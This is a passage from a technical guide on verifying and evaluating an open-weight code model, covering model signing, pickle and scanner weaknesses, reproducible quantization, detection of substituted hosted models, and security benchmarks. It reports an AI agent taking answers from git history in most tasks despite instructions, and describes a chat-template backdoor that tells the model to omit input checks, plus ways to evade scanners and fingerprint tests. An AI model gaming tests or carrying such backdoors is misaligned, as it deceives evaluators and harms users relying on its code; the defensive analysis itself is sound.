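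Signing has been slower to reach the general-purpose registries. When the signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) noted that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a later prototype on Kaggle, Google's registry, that automatically signs each model at upload with the uploader's account identity. This is convenient for publishers, but the signature proves only which account uploaded the model. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have obtained a valid signature in the same way. The firm therefore has to learn directly from Northlake which identity to expect.

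*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines a signature's guarantee as the assurance that nobody altered the files after the producer signed them and before the user verified them. An insider could still alter a model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. A signature alone gives no information about the model's behavior. A producer can add signed claims about training or test scores, but the user then has to decide whether to believe the producer.

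The guarantee also doesn't cover changes made after the user verifies the files. If the firm checks Heron Coder on Monday and someone alters the stored copy on Tuesday, the servers will load the altered copy on Wednesday. CoSAI therefore advises verifying the files again immediately before loading them.

Hashing a model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model of 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. A standard hash function processes a file from beginning to end, so the work is hard to split. Their system, Sentry, instead divides the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, and combines the results, for example with a Merkle tree. The tree hashes the block hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. Sentry does this as the model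 arrives in the GPU's memory, so it also detects tampering on the user's own disks. It can also authenticate individual items in a dataset, which helps when training data comes from several suppliers.

Gan and Ghodsi measured Sentry at up to 269 times the speed of their processor-based comparison for models and 180 times for datasets. Sentry assumes that the machines doing the signing and verifying are secure, so it does not protect a server that an attacker already controls. A conventional check that takes a minute or two is good enough for a firm that loads one model when a server restarts. Sentry is more useful to operators who load large models constantly.

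### Formats that can run code

Authentic files can still be dangerous to open. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most instructions create harmless things such as lists and numbers, but some can import a function already installed on the machine and call it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a file that imports the function for running operating-system commands and passes it a command chosen by the attacker. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has produced any tokens.

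The safetensors and GGUF formats remove this risk by storing only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to import or call functions. A malformed file might still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, so the firm should keep that program up to date and load the file in isolation the first time.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) explains that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file in the same repository. Downloading the whole repository fetches both, so teams should download only the files they need and set their software to refuse pickle.

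If a model exists only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can open it and block every function not on an approved list. But some harmless models need functions that are not on the list. Qin and colleagues report that the loader from the PickleBall study failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. Most teams choosing a code model can avoid the problem by requiring safetensors or GGUF.

### What scanners catch and miss

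A scanner inspects a pickle file for dangerous instructions without loading it. Qin and colleagues ran three open-source scanners on 715 files, 706 of them harmless and mostly from public repositories. *Beyond F1*, an eBay study by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), used 135 groups of synthetic files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. The results differ partly because the studies used different files, but both found some scanners that often reached no verdict and others that flagged nearly everything.

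| Scanner | Files scanned (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Groups with a verdict (Lan and colleagues) | Harmless groups flagged (Lan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | 49.6% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 92.3% |

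The percentages of harmless files flagged exclude files on which the scanner reached no verdict. This makes ModelScan look better than it is, because it made no mistakes in the eBay test but reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If an admission gate treats "no finding" as a pass, it will admit all 48. The gate should reject any file that the scanner could not finish analyzing.

Fickling had the opposite problem in that test. It flagged every group it returned a verdict on, so its warnings did not separate malicious files from harmless ones. Lan and colleagues point out that the harmless files contained unusual constructions that are reasonable for a cautious scanner to flag. But a reviewer who sees a warning on nearly every file will soon stop reading the warnings.

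Attackers can also design files to evade scanners. Some malicious files hide pickle data where the loading program will find it but the scanner will not, and all three scanners in the study by Qin and colleagues failed to scan seven examples. The researchers also discovered a new technique that exploits a table Python keeps so that pickle files can refer to functions by number. A malicious file can change the table and then call a dangerous function by number, without naming it. ModelScan completed its analysis of two such files and reported no problem.

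Hugging Face's own labels, which come from PickleScan, also gave false alarms. Qin and colleagues examined popular files and found no malicious behavior in any of the 21 labeled "unsafe".

Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps look like normal loading. In a test on 1,051 files, it caught all 92 malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is much better than the older tools, but with only 92 malicious files tested, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and attackers will adapt to any scanner they can download. A clean scan is therefore weaker protection than refusing pickle altogether.

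### Chat templates and configuration files

A chat template is a short piece of code that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. It inserts the markers that separate the user's words from the model's and can add standing instructions. In a GGUF file, the template sits in the metadata beside the weights, and the serving software loads it automatically. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools, without access to the training or the user's servers.

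The template can therefore carry a backdoor even if the developer's weights are unaltered. In an invented example, "millrace" could add a line to Heron Coder's template that checks each request for the word "payment" and, if it appears, inserts an instruction to leave out input checks. The programmer who made the request would see only the resulting code. A pickle scanner would not flag the addition, because it is just a conditional statement and a sentence of English.

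This is easy to check because a template is readable text, usually no more than a few hundred lines. The firm should extract it from the GGUF file and compare it character by character with the template in Northlake's original release. Any difference needs an explanation, though some are innocent, since people who convert models sometimes fix formatting bugs.

The firm should compare configuration files in the same way. Some can cause the loading software to run Python scripts from the repository, and the firm should leave that option off unless someone has read the scripts. In July, an intruder got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code using both a loading script and a template hidden in a configuration file.

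### What determines a quantized copy

All these checks leave open whether the weights in the firm's 4-bit file are a faithful copy of Northlake's. Liu and Tsai write the process as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *Q* is the quantized copy and *T* is the conversion. The conversion has five inputs:

- *W* is the original weights.
- *θ* is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model.
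- *C* is an optional calibration file, made by running the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most.
- *M* is everything else in the file, including the tokenizer and the chat template.
- *E* is the environment: the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

The environment matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. If it rounds the product to 1.23 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0021. Some processors can multiply and add with a single rounding, and whether they do depends on the compiler. When the conversion program searches for the best scale for a block of weights, two candidates may be almost equally good, and a tiny rounding difference can change which one it selects. A different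 scale changes the stored codes in that block.

Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Apple computer and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. Repeated runs on one machine always gave identical files, but the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested. With the combined operation switched off, the files matched in all four formats. The change had no measurable effect on the model's ability to predict text. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the most widely used program for this conversion, had not yet made that setting its default.

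Northlake's signature covers only the original weights, so it does not help anyone who runs the converted copy, which has different bytes and hashes. A signature from "millrace" would not help either, because a dishonest converter could sign an altered copy. To connect the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the result with the copy.

### The audit and the rebuild trial

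As the first section noted, Liu and Tsai audited 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded the build environment in the files or on the model card, though 19 cards named the llama.cpp release. The omission is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

Most of the other inputs were available. For 148 of the 198 repositories, an outsider could obtain both the full-precision weights and any calibration file. This count is generous because it includes repositories whose full-precision weights were available only from the declared base model, which may not be the exact model the publisher converted. Counting only repositories that contain the full-precision weights themselves lowers the number to 111.

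Even without the record, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a file by guessing the environment and checking whether the hashes match. The researchers tried this on a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by one publisher. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

The cards had omitted how the compiler handled the combined multiplication and addition. They had also omitted the full recipe, which "Q4_K_M", the usual label for this kind of 4-bit file, does not fully describe. In three of the models, the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than the label implies. The finished file records the precision of each part, so an outsider can recover the recipe from it. Supplying both settings produced the seven exact matches mentioned earlier on x86 processors, but only five on ARM. The file that failed on both came from an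 older llama.cpp release that adapts to the machine that compiles it, and none of the six environments tried gave a match.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. For one model, the researchers recomputed it from the same text with the same llama.cpp release, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 5 parts in 100,000, but converting the model with the recomputed file changed 141 of its 335 tensors (blocks of numbers). A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, not just name the text used to compute it.

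Debian's rate of more than 96% comes from a different test, in which the project builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. The audit checked whether publishers had disclosed enough for an outsider to attempt a rebuild. The result of zero therefore reflects record-keeping, and seven out of eight comes from a single publisher that discloses more than most. The comparison is still useful because Debian's packages once had similar problems. Many of the differences between package builds came from incidental details such as timestamps, which the project could standardize. In quantized models the differences are in the weights, so publishers have to record the environment or choose settings whose output doesn't depend on it, either of which takes little effort for new files.

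### Why an approximate match is not enough

If the firm cannot reproduce a file exactly, it could accept one that differs only slightly from its own rebuild. This comparison can establish lineage, as the previous section explained, but is much weaker at detecting tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million small random changes to a 1.5-billion-weight model could pass as ordinary differences between environments.

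A deliberate attacker can affect a model's behavior by changing far fewer numbers. The researchers altered only those stored for a single token and kept every change too small for their statistical checks to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but it shows that a model's file can pass a similarity test even when the model behaves differently.

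Rebuilding a random sample of the file saves less work when fewer blocks have been altered. If someone has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a verifier rebuilds *k* of them at random, the chance of finding an altered block is at least 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered blocks, the verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file. To have the same chance of catching a single altered block, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file, so rebuilding all of it takes little more work.

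An exact match proves that the copy is faithful, but the original could still be harmful. If Northlake's weights contain a backdoor, a faithful copy will contain whatever the backdoor becomes after conversion. Liu and Tsai also point to published attacks in which someone prepares the original weights so that the harmful behavior appears only after quantization. An honest conversion then triggers that behavior, and a rebuild still matches exactly.

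### Quantizing in-house or trusting a publisher

Making its own file from Northlake's original weights is a better choice for the firm here than keeping the one from "millrace". The firm has to download about four times as much data, verify the files against Northlake's hashes and signature, and run the conversion, which llama.cpp performs on ordinary processors. "Millrace" is then no longer part of the file's lineage, and the firm doesn't have to reconstruct a stranger's settings. It should record the llama.cpp release, the compiler settings, the recipe and the hash of any calibration file, and switch off the combined arithmetic so that another machine can repeat the work. It can then sign the result with its own key and have its servers verify that signature whenever they load the model.

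The main reason to use a publisher's copy is quality, since an experienced converter may know which parts of a model degrade most at 4 bits and keep them at higher precision. The firm can get much of that benefit by applying the recipe in the publisher's file to Northlake's weights. A published copy is a reasonable choice if Northlake made and signed it, or if an independent party has rebuilt it exactly. It may also be the only option if the full-precision weights are not public.

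Neither option guarantees that the copy works. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files that found defects even in official releases, with no warning to the user. The firm should therefore run its acceptance tests on the 4-bit copy it plans to deploy, because results from Northlake's original may not apply to it.

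## Checking that a hosted service runs the model it names

A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash. Suppose the firm keeps its private code on its own servers but considers renting Heron Coder from a hosting company for its open-source projects. Every response will carry the name "Heron Coder 30B", but the host's software adds that name and could add it whatever model was running. The firm can compare the host's outputs with those of a copy it trusts, ask for a report from hardware that measures what it has loaded, or rely on a contract.

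### Why the served model can differ from the named one

The most obvious reason for a provider to substitute a different model is to cut costs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save memory and computing by serving a quantized copy or a smaller model from the same family. It may also redirect requests to another model, but only when its servers are busy. A reseller, which forwards requests to someone else's service, can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. An honest host can also make a mistake, such as running the right weights with the wrong chat template or sampling settings.

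The simplest checks detect few substitutions. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models named only their family and developer, and they answered questions about size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could usually make a model claim to be another. Benchmark scores were not much better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized to 8 bits, a gap that few customers could afford to measure reliably.

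### Comparing two samples of output

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. For Heron Coder, the test would work like this:

1. The firm chooses 20 to 25 prompts, preferably from its own work.
2. It runs Northlake's published weights on a machine it controls and collects about ten completions per prompt. This is the reference sample.
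3. It collects the same number from the host, with the same sampling settings.
4. It takes pairs of completions of the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only text. It averages this count within the reference sample (*a*), within the host's sample (*b*) and between the two samples (*c*). The distance is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, which is close to zero if both samples come from the same model.
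5. It mixes all the completions together, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again. After 1,000 such shuffles, it knows how large a distance chance alone tends to produce.

Suppose completions match at an average of 12 positions within each sample and 11 between the samples. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 2 or more, the firm can conclude that the host's output differs from the reference.

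In simulations with ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it would typically miss about one such change in four. Comparing characters instead of tokens made the test weaker, but it still detected every swap between unrelated models and about three in four swaps within the Llama family.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models and nine providers. They flagged the 11 that differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Coding and chat prompts exposed more differences than prompts to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, although their completions were also five times as long. A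 team buying a code model should therefore test it with coding prompts.

A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse, because the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. The distance also does not identify the cause.

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same test. The test's power stayed below 20% against quantized versions of smaller models. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider used a quantized copy for only one request in five. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider never uses a quantized copy.

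### When the weights are secret

Only the developer has reference weights for a closed model, so a customer buying through a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference instead. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five simple prompts that ask for a random choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models choose some answers more often than others, and these answers differ from model to model. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two services gave each answer. The researchers then combine the five results so that one highly informative prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

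Building the reference takes 5,000 requests, which cost $0.06 to $0.96 for the four models priced. Each later audit takes 250 requests and costs $0.003 to $0.048. For those four models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. That average includes 15 substitutes for every honest service, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. The test also responds to changed settings, and for some models a minor change made an honest service fail. Every substitute was a different model from the one named, so the results do not measure how well the test detects a quantized copy.

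Resellers can also mix genuine and substitute answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates the proportion by asking for random numbers or strings and counting responses that would be unusual for the genuine model. If such responses make up a share *a* of the genuine model's output, *q* of the substitute's and *f* of the service's, the substituted fraction is (*f* − *a*)/(*q* − *a*). For example, if *a* is 2%, *q* is 42% and *f* is 14%, the fraction is 12/40, or 30% of requests. On pairs of models that the prompts could separate well enough, the test caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. Estimating the fraction this precisely requires samples from the substitute, so the auditor has to guess which models a reseller might use.

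### What unofficial resellers served

Some resellers offer closed models, often in countries the developers do not serve, without documenting where requests go. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of diagnostic questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

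Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so 11 failures are unlikely to be due to chance. But some individual matches are doubtful. Two endpoints matched a larger model from the same family as the one advertised, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. The services were also chosen partly for their popularity, and the result does not apply to hosting companies in general.

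Price did not predict quality among these 24 endpoints, though the sample is small. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A team that buys through a reseller therefore still has to run its acceptance tests on the reseller's endpoint.

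### Tests based on token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They average each token's values over several requests, then compare the averages from two periods or two services. As in Model Equality Testing, they shuffle the results at random to estimate how much difference to expect by chance.

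On 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models, the method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 50% for guessing. Sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method requires.

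This test is best at detecting change. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent record of what the providers had done, so they could not confirm the changes or tell new weights from new serving software. For a closed model bought directly from its developer, comparison with earlier samples is often the only test available. It cannot show that the earlier samples came from the right model.

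If the weights are public, the host need not return probabilities, because the customer can compute them on its own copy of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this case. Serving software often picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise depends on a starting number called a seed. If the host and the customer use the same seed, the customer's copy should pick nearly all the same tokens, and in the paper's experiments more than 98% matched. When the two picks differ, the test measures how far the host's token scored below the top token on the customer's copy. Different weights produce larger gaps than rounding, which usually produces small ones.

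About 300 tokens of output were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The firm could use this test on Heron Coder if the host lets customers set the seed. Otherwise, the firm can request output with randomness switched off and replay that.

### Why the right weights can give different results

Switching off the randomness and requiring identical text would reject even services that run the model they name. Tiny rounding differences can change a token, and the rounding depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing this number altered 0.51% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens on a set of coding problems. If that rate were constant, a 200-token function would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one changed token, and everything after it could differ too. Cai and colleagues compared commercial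 services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts and never got an exact match.

Statistical tests allow for differences between acceptable setups only if the reference outputs include them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level GPU software. Karvonen and colleagues recommend collecting reference outputs from every setup the customer considers acceptable, such as two types of GPU. This reduces false alarms but makes small deviations harder to detect.

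### Moonshot's check of its vendors

For a coding agent, the most damaging differences may be in tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a command or edit a file. Many companies sell access to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models, and after complaints about tool calls, Moonshot began testing these vendors publicly. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor 4,000 requests.

The first is whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. Precision is the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor's model also made. The score, called F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when compared with itself on repeated runs of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so the company set the pass mark at 80%. The second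 measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results for that version from November 15, 2025:

| Service or software | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM, run directly | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

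None of this proves that a vendor substituted another model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the genuine weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and at first got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. Empty messages also put stray code in the prompt, and vLLM discarded calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

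After repairs, mainly to the chat template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 were still invalid. Some of these were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with extra software that restricts which tokens the model can produce. At four commercial vendors, 72% to 73% of calls were in the right format, close to vLLM's 76%, so those vendors may have lacked this safeguard.

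Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader successor, released with Kimi K2.6. The paper attributes many of the earlier anomalies to wrong sampling settings, so the successor checks those first. The other five checks cover image input, tool calls, a full coding task and long outputs, which can expose quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable before adoption but too slow for daily use.

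Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the vendors it grades. Buyers can repeat much of the testing themselves, because half of the original tool-call test set is public and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* provides a separate implementation. However, vendors can also tune their services to the public questions.

### How a provider can evade a test

A dishonest provider can recognize test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Fixed benchmarks are easy to spot, and so are requests to pick a random color, which a coding service probably rarely receives. *KBF* (2026) uses less conspicuous prompts. They are factual questions at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge, which that model can still answer consistently but others may not. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the answers that a fingerprinting test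 expects.

The firm can make evasion harder by drawing its test prompts from ordinary requests and sending them from its normal account at irregular times. The seed-based test suits this approach because it can replay almost any real request, whereas Model Equality Testing has to repeat each prompt about ten times. If the provider doesn't know which requests the firm will replay, it has to serve the right model nearly all the time to avoid detection.

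### Hardware that reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the serving software starts there, the hardware records the software's hash and signs a report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The software can also hash the weights it loads and include that hash in the report. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. If the connection ended elsewhere, the provider could show a report from one machine and answer the requests from another.

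This addresses substitution directly, without test prompts. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slows an 8-billion-weight model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64 at once. They did not measure larger models spread over many GPUs.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. The provider needs suitable hardware and must offer the reports, and outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software to know what its hash means. The customer also needs a trustworthy hash for the weights. If the host serves a quantized copy, getting that hash again means reproducing the conversion. For a closed model, the hash can show that the weights are unchanged since last month, but not which model they belong to. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that an operator with physical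 access cannot extract the signing key.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days of computation.

### What to put in the contract

Few hosts offer such proof, so the firm needs written commitments that its tests can check. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The contract should therefore require the host to disclose the following:

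- **Version identifiers.** Each response should carry an identifier for a fixed version, not a name such as "latest" that can move to a new model. For an open-weight model, the identifier should correspond to the hash of the weights, their precision, the chat template and the serving software. If the host ever falls back to another model, the response should name that model.
- **Notice of change.** The host should announce changes to any of those items, and to default settings or hidden instructions, early enough for the firm to rerun its acceptance tests. Emergency security fixes can go ahead at once if the host reports them promptly.
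- **Retention of old versions.** The old version should stay available beside the new one so that the firm can compare them and switch back. The period should match the time a replacement would take.

The firm should also secure the right to test the service and, where possible, access to token probabilities. The contract should name the test, the reference setup and the pass mark. Because a harmless software update can cause a failure, a failed test should first lead to a repeat test and a written explanation. If the host cannot explain the difference, the firm should have the right to end the contract or receive a refund.

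The firm needs its own records to support such a claim. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise keeping the raw response to each request, along with the endpoint's address, model identifier, response time and token count. They also recommend repeating a few identity questions every day or every few thousand requests, since a service can switch models at any time.

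## Testing the quality and security of the code it writes

The firm now has its own 4-bit copy of Heron Coder, made from weights it has verified, but it doesn't know how good the model's code is. To find out, it needs an acceptance test consisting of a set of tasks, a way to score the results and a pass mark for each score.

### Setting the pass marks

The firm should write down its pass marks before the first run, because people who have seen a score can usually find a reason to accept it. It should also set the number of runs for each mark, since any mark will sometimes reject a good model or admit a bad one.

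Suppose the firm accepts a model if at most two of its 200 working changes contain a serious flaw. A model with a 1% flaw rate will pass 68% of the time, and a model with a 3% rate will pass 6% of the time. If the firm allows no flaws, the 3% model will almost never pass, but the 1% model will pass only 13% of the time. Testing more changes is the only way to reduce both the chance of accepting the worse model and the chance of rejecting the better one.

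The pass marks should also be realistic. On published security tests, the best configurations leave a known flaw in more than half of their working programs, so a firm that demands perfection on similar tasks will reject every model. It is better to compare the model with whatever the team uses now, whether another model or its own developers, scored on the same tasks.

### Drawing tasks from closed issues

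A closed issue in the firm's own tracker is a good starting point for a test task because it comes with a description, the code as it stood before the change, the accepted solution and often some tests. The firm should pick issues at random from each kind of work it plans to give the model, because people who choose by hand tend to pick tidy ones.

When the firm restores old code to prepare a task, the repository's git history usually still contains the solution, and telling the model not to look there is not enough. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in the open-source tool SWE-Agent, took answers from the git history in 163 of 200 tasks despite instructions not to. The firm should delete the history, block network access and keep the tests where the agent cannot read them.

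For security tasks, the firm can start from vulnerabilities it has already fixed. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks this way from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained each flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Each task has separate functional and security tests, and the researchers checked them in several ways:

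- The original, vulnerable code must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests.
- The repaired code must pass both.
- The vulnerable code must still fail the security tests when someone pastes in the lines of the fix as comments. This exposes tests that search the source text instead of observing what the program does.

Many candidate tasks fail such checks. Wu and colleagues began preparing 326 vulnerabilities, of which 247 reached the final selection. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited the quality of *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test of simple questions, and discarded 115 of 251 question families for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. The firm should plan to build more tasks than it needs.

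The firm should also keep the finished tasks private, since published tasks may later end up in a model's training data. Testing a hosted model discloses the tasks to its provider, so the firm should hold some back for later use.

### Testing the whole configuration

A model's score depends heavily on the coding tool it runs in. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, tested Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model produced working code on 59.8% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 19.0% (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 72.6% and 29% for the same model on the same tasks in Cursor. Each combination ran only once per task, so chance may explain part of the difference. The effect varies by model. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 wrote working code far more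 often in Cursor than in OpenAI's Codex (84.9% against 62.6%), but its security scores were close (24.0% and 22.4%).

The prompt matters too. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to every task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. A team that plans to use such an instruction should include it when testing each model, because its effect can vary between models.

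The firm should therefore test exactly what its developers will use: the 4-bit file, its chat template, the serving software, the sampling settings, the agent program, the standing instructions and the list of tools. It should record the version or hash of each.

### Ways of scoring security

Functional tests are very weak evidence of security. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. The secure version copies an array's data and then stores its length. If someone swaps those two steps, a later safety check passes when it should fail, yet every functional test in the project still succeeds.

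**Static analysis** examines source code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a flaw. It takes little enough effort to apply to every result, but it tends to miss flaws with no distinctive pattern, such as a missing check on who may read a record. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a consulting firm's study of five models, reports exploitable flaws that standard scanners missed and only security testing revealed. Scanners can also flag harmless code, so the raw number of warnings is a poor score.

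Working attacks give firmer evidence. BaxBench, an academic benchmark, has a model write the server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks cover 28 scenarios, each in 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark starts the finished application, checks that it works, and then attacks it. Some attacks send hostile input, such as a database command hidden in a form field, and check whether the application leaks data. Others inspect what the application has stored for problems such as plain-text passwords.

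Attacking code can prove that it has a flaw but can't rule out flaws that the attacks miss, so a security score based on attacks is an upper limit on how secure the code is. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically generated new attacks for 28 scenarios that already had human-written ones. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the originals did. Most of these results were not false alarms, since a manual audit of all 71 new attacks found only one unsound.

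Testers must also decide how to count broken programs. No attack can succeed against an application that does not start, so BaxBench gives credit for security only to programs that pass all the functional checks. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, points out that this would exclude most applications written by a compact model such as Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion weights, the same as Heron Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, instead attacked every application that ran and let users sign up and log in. The firm should report both the share of all runs that produce a working, secure program and the share of working programs that have a security flaw.

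**Expert review** can find flaws that nobody has written an attack for, including mistakes in business rules. It is slow, and there is little good evidence on how much it misses. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a collection of 66 real vulnerabilities at the design-software company Figma that both human review and static analysis had missed. Outside researchers reported 46 of them, and incidents and audits revealed the rest. The collection shows that reviewers miss serious flaws, but not how often, because it leaves out the flaws they caught.

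Figma's AI reviewers together caught 75.8% of those 66 flaws. But in *SecProbe* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities, the best configuration succeeded on only 28.33% of tasks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average, but without that request, no model warned the user about the flaw in more than 12% of cases. A team that wants to use a model as a reviewer should test it separately on code with known flaws.

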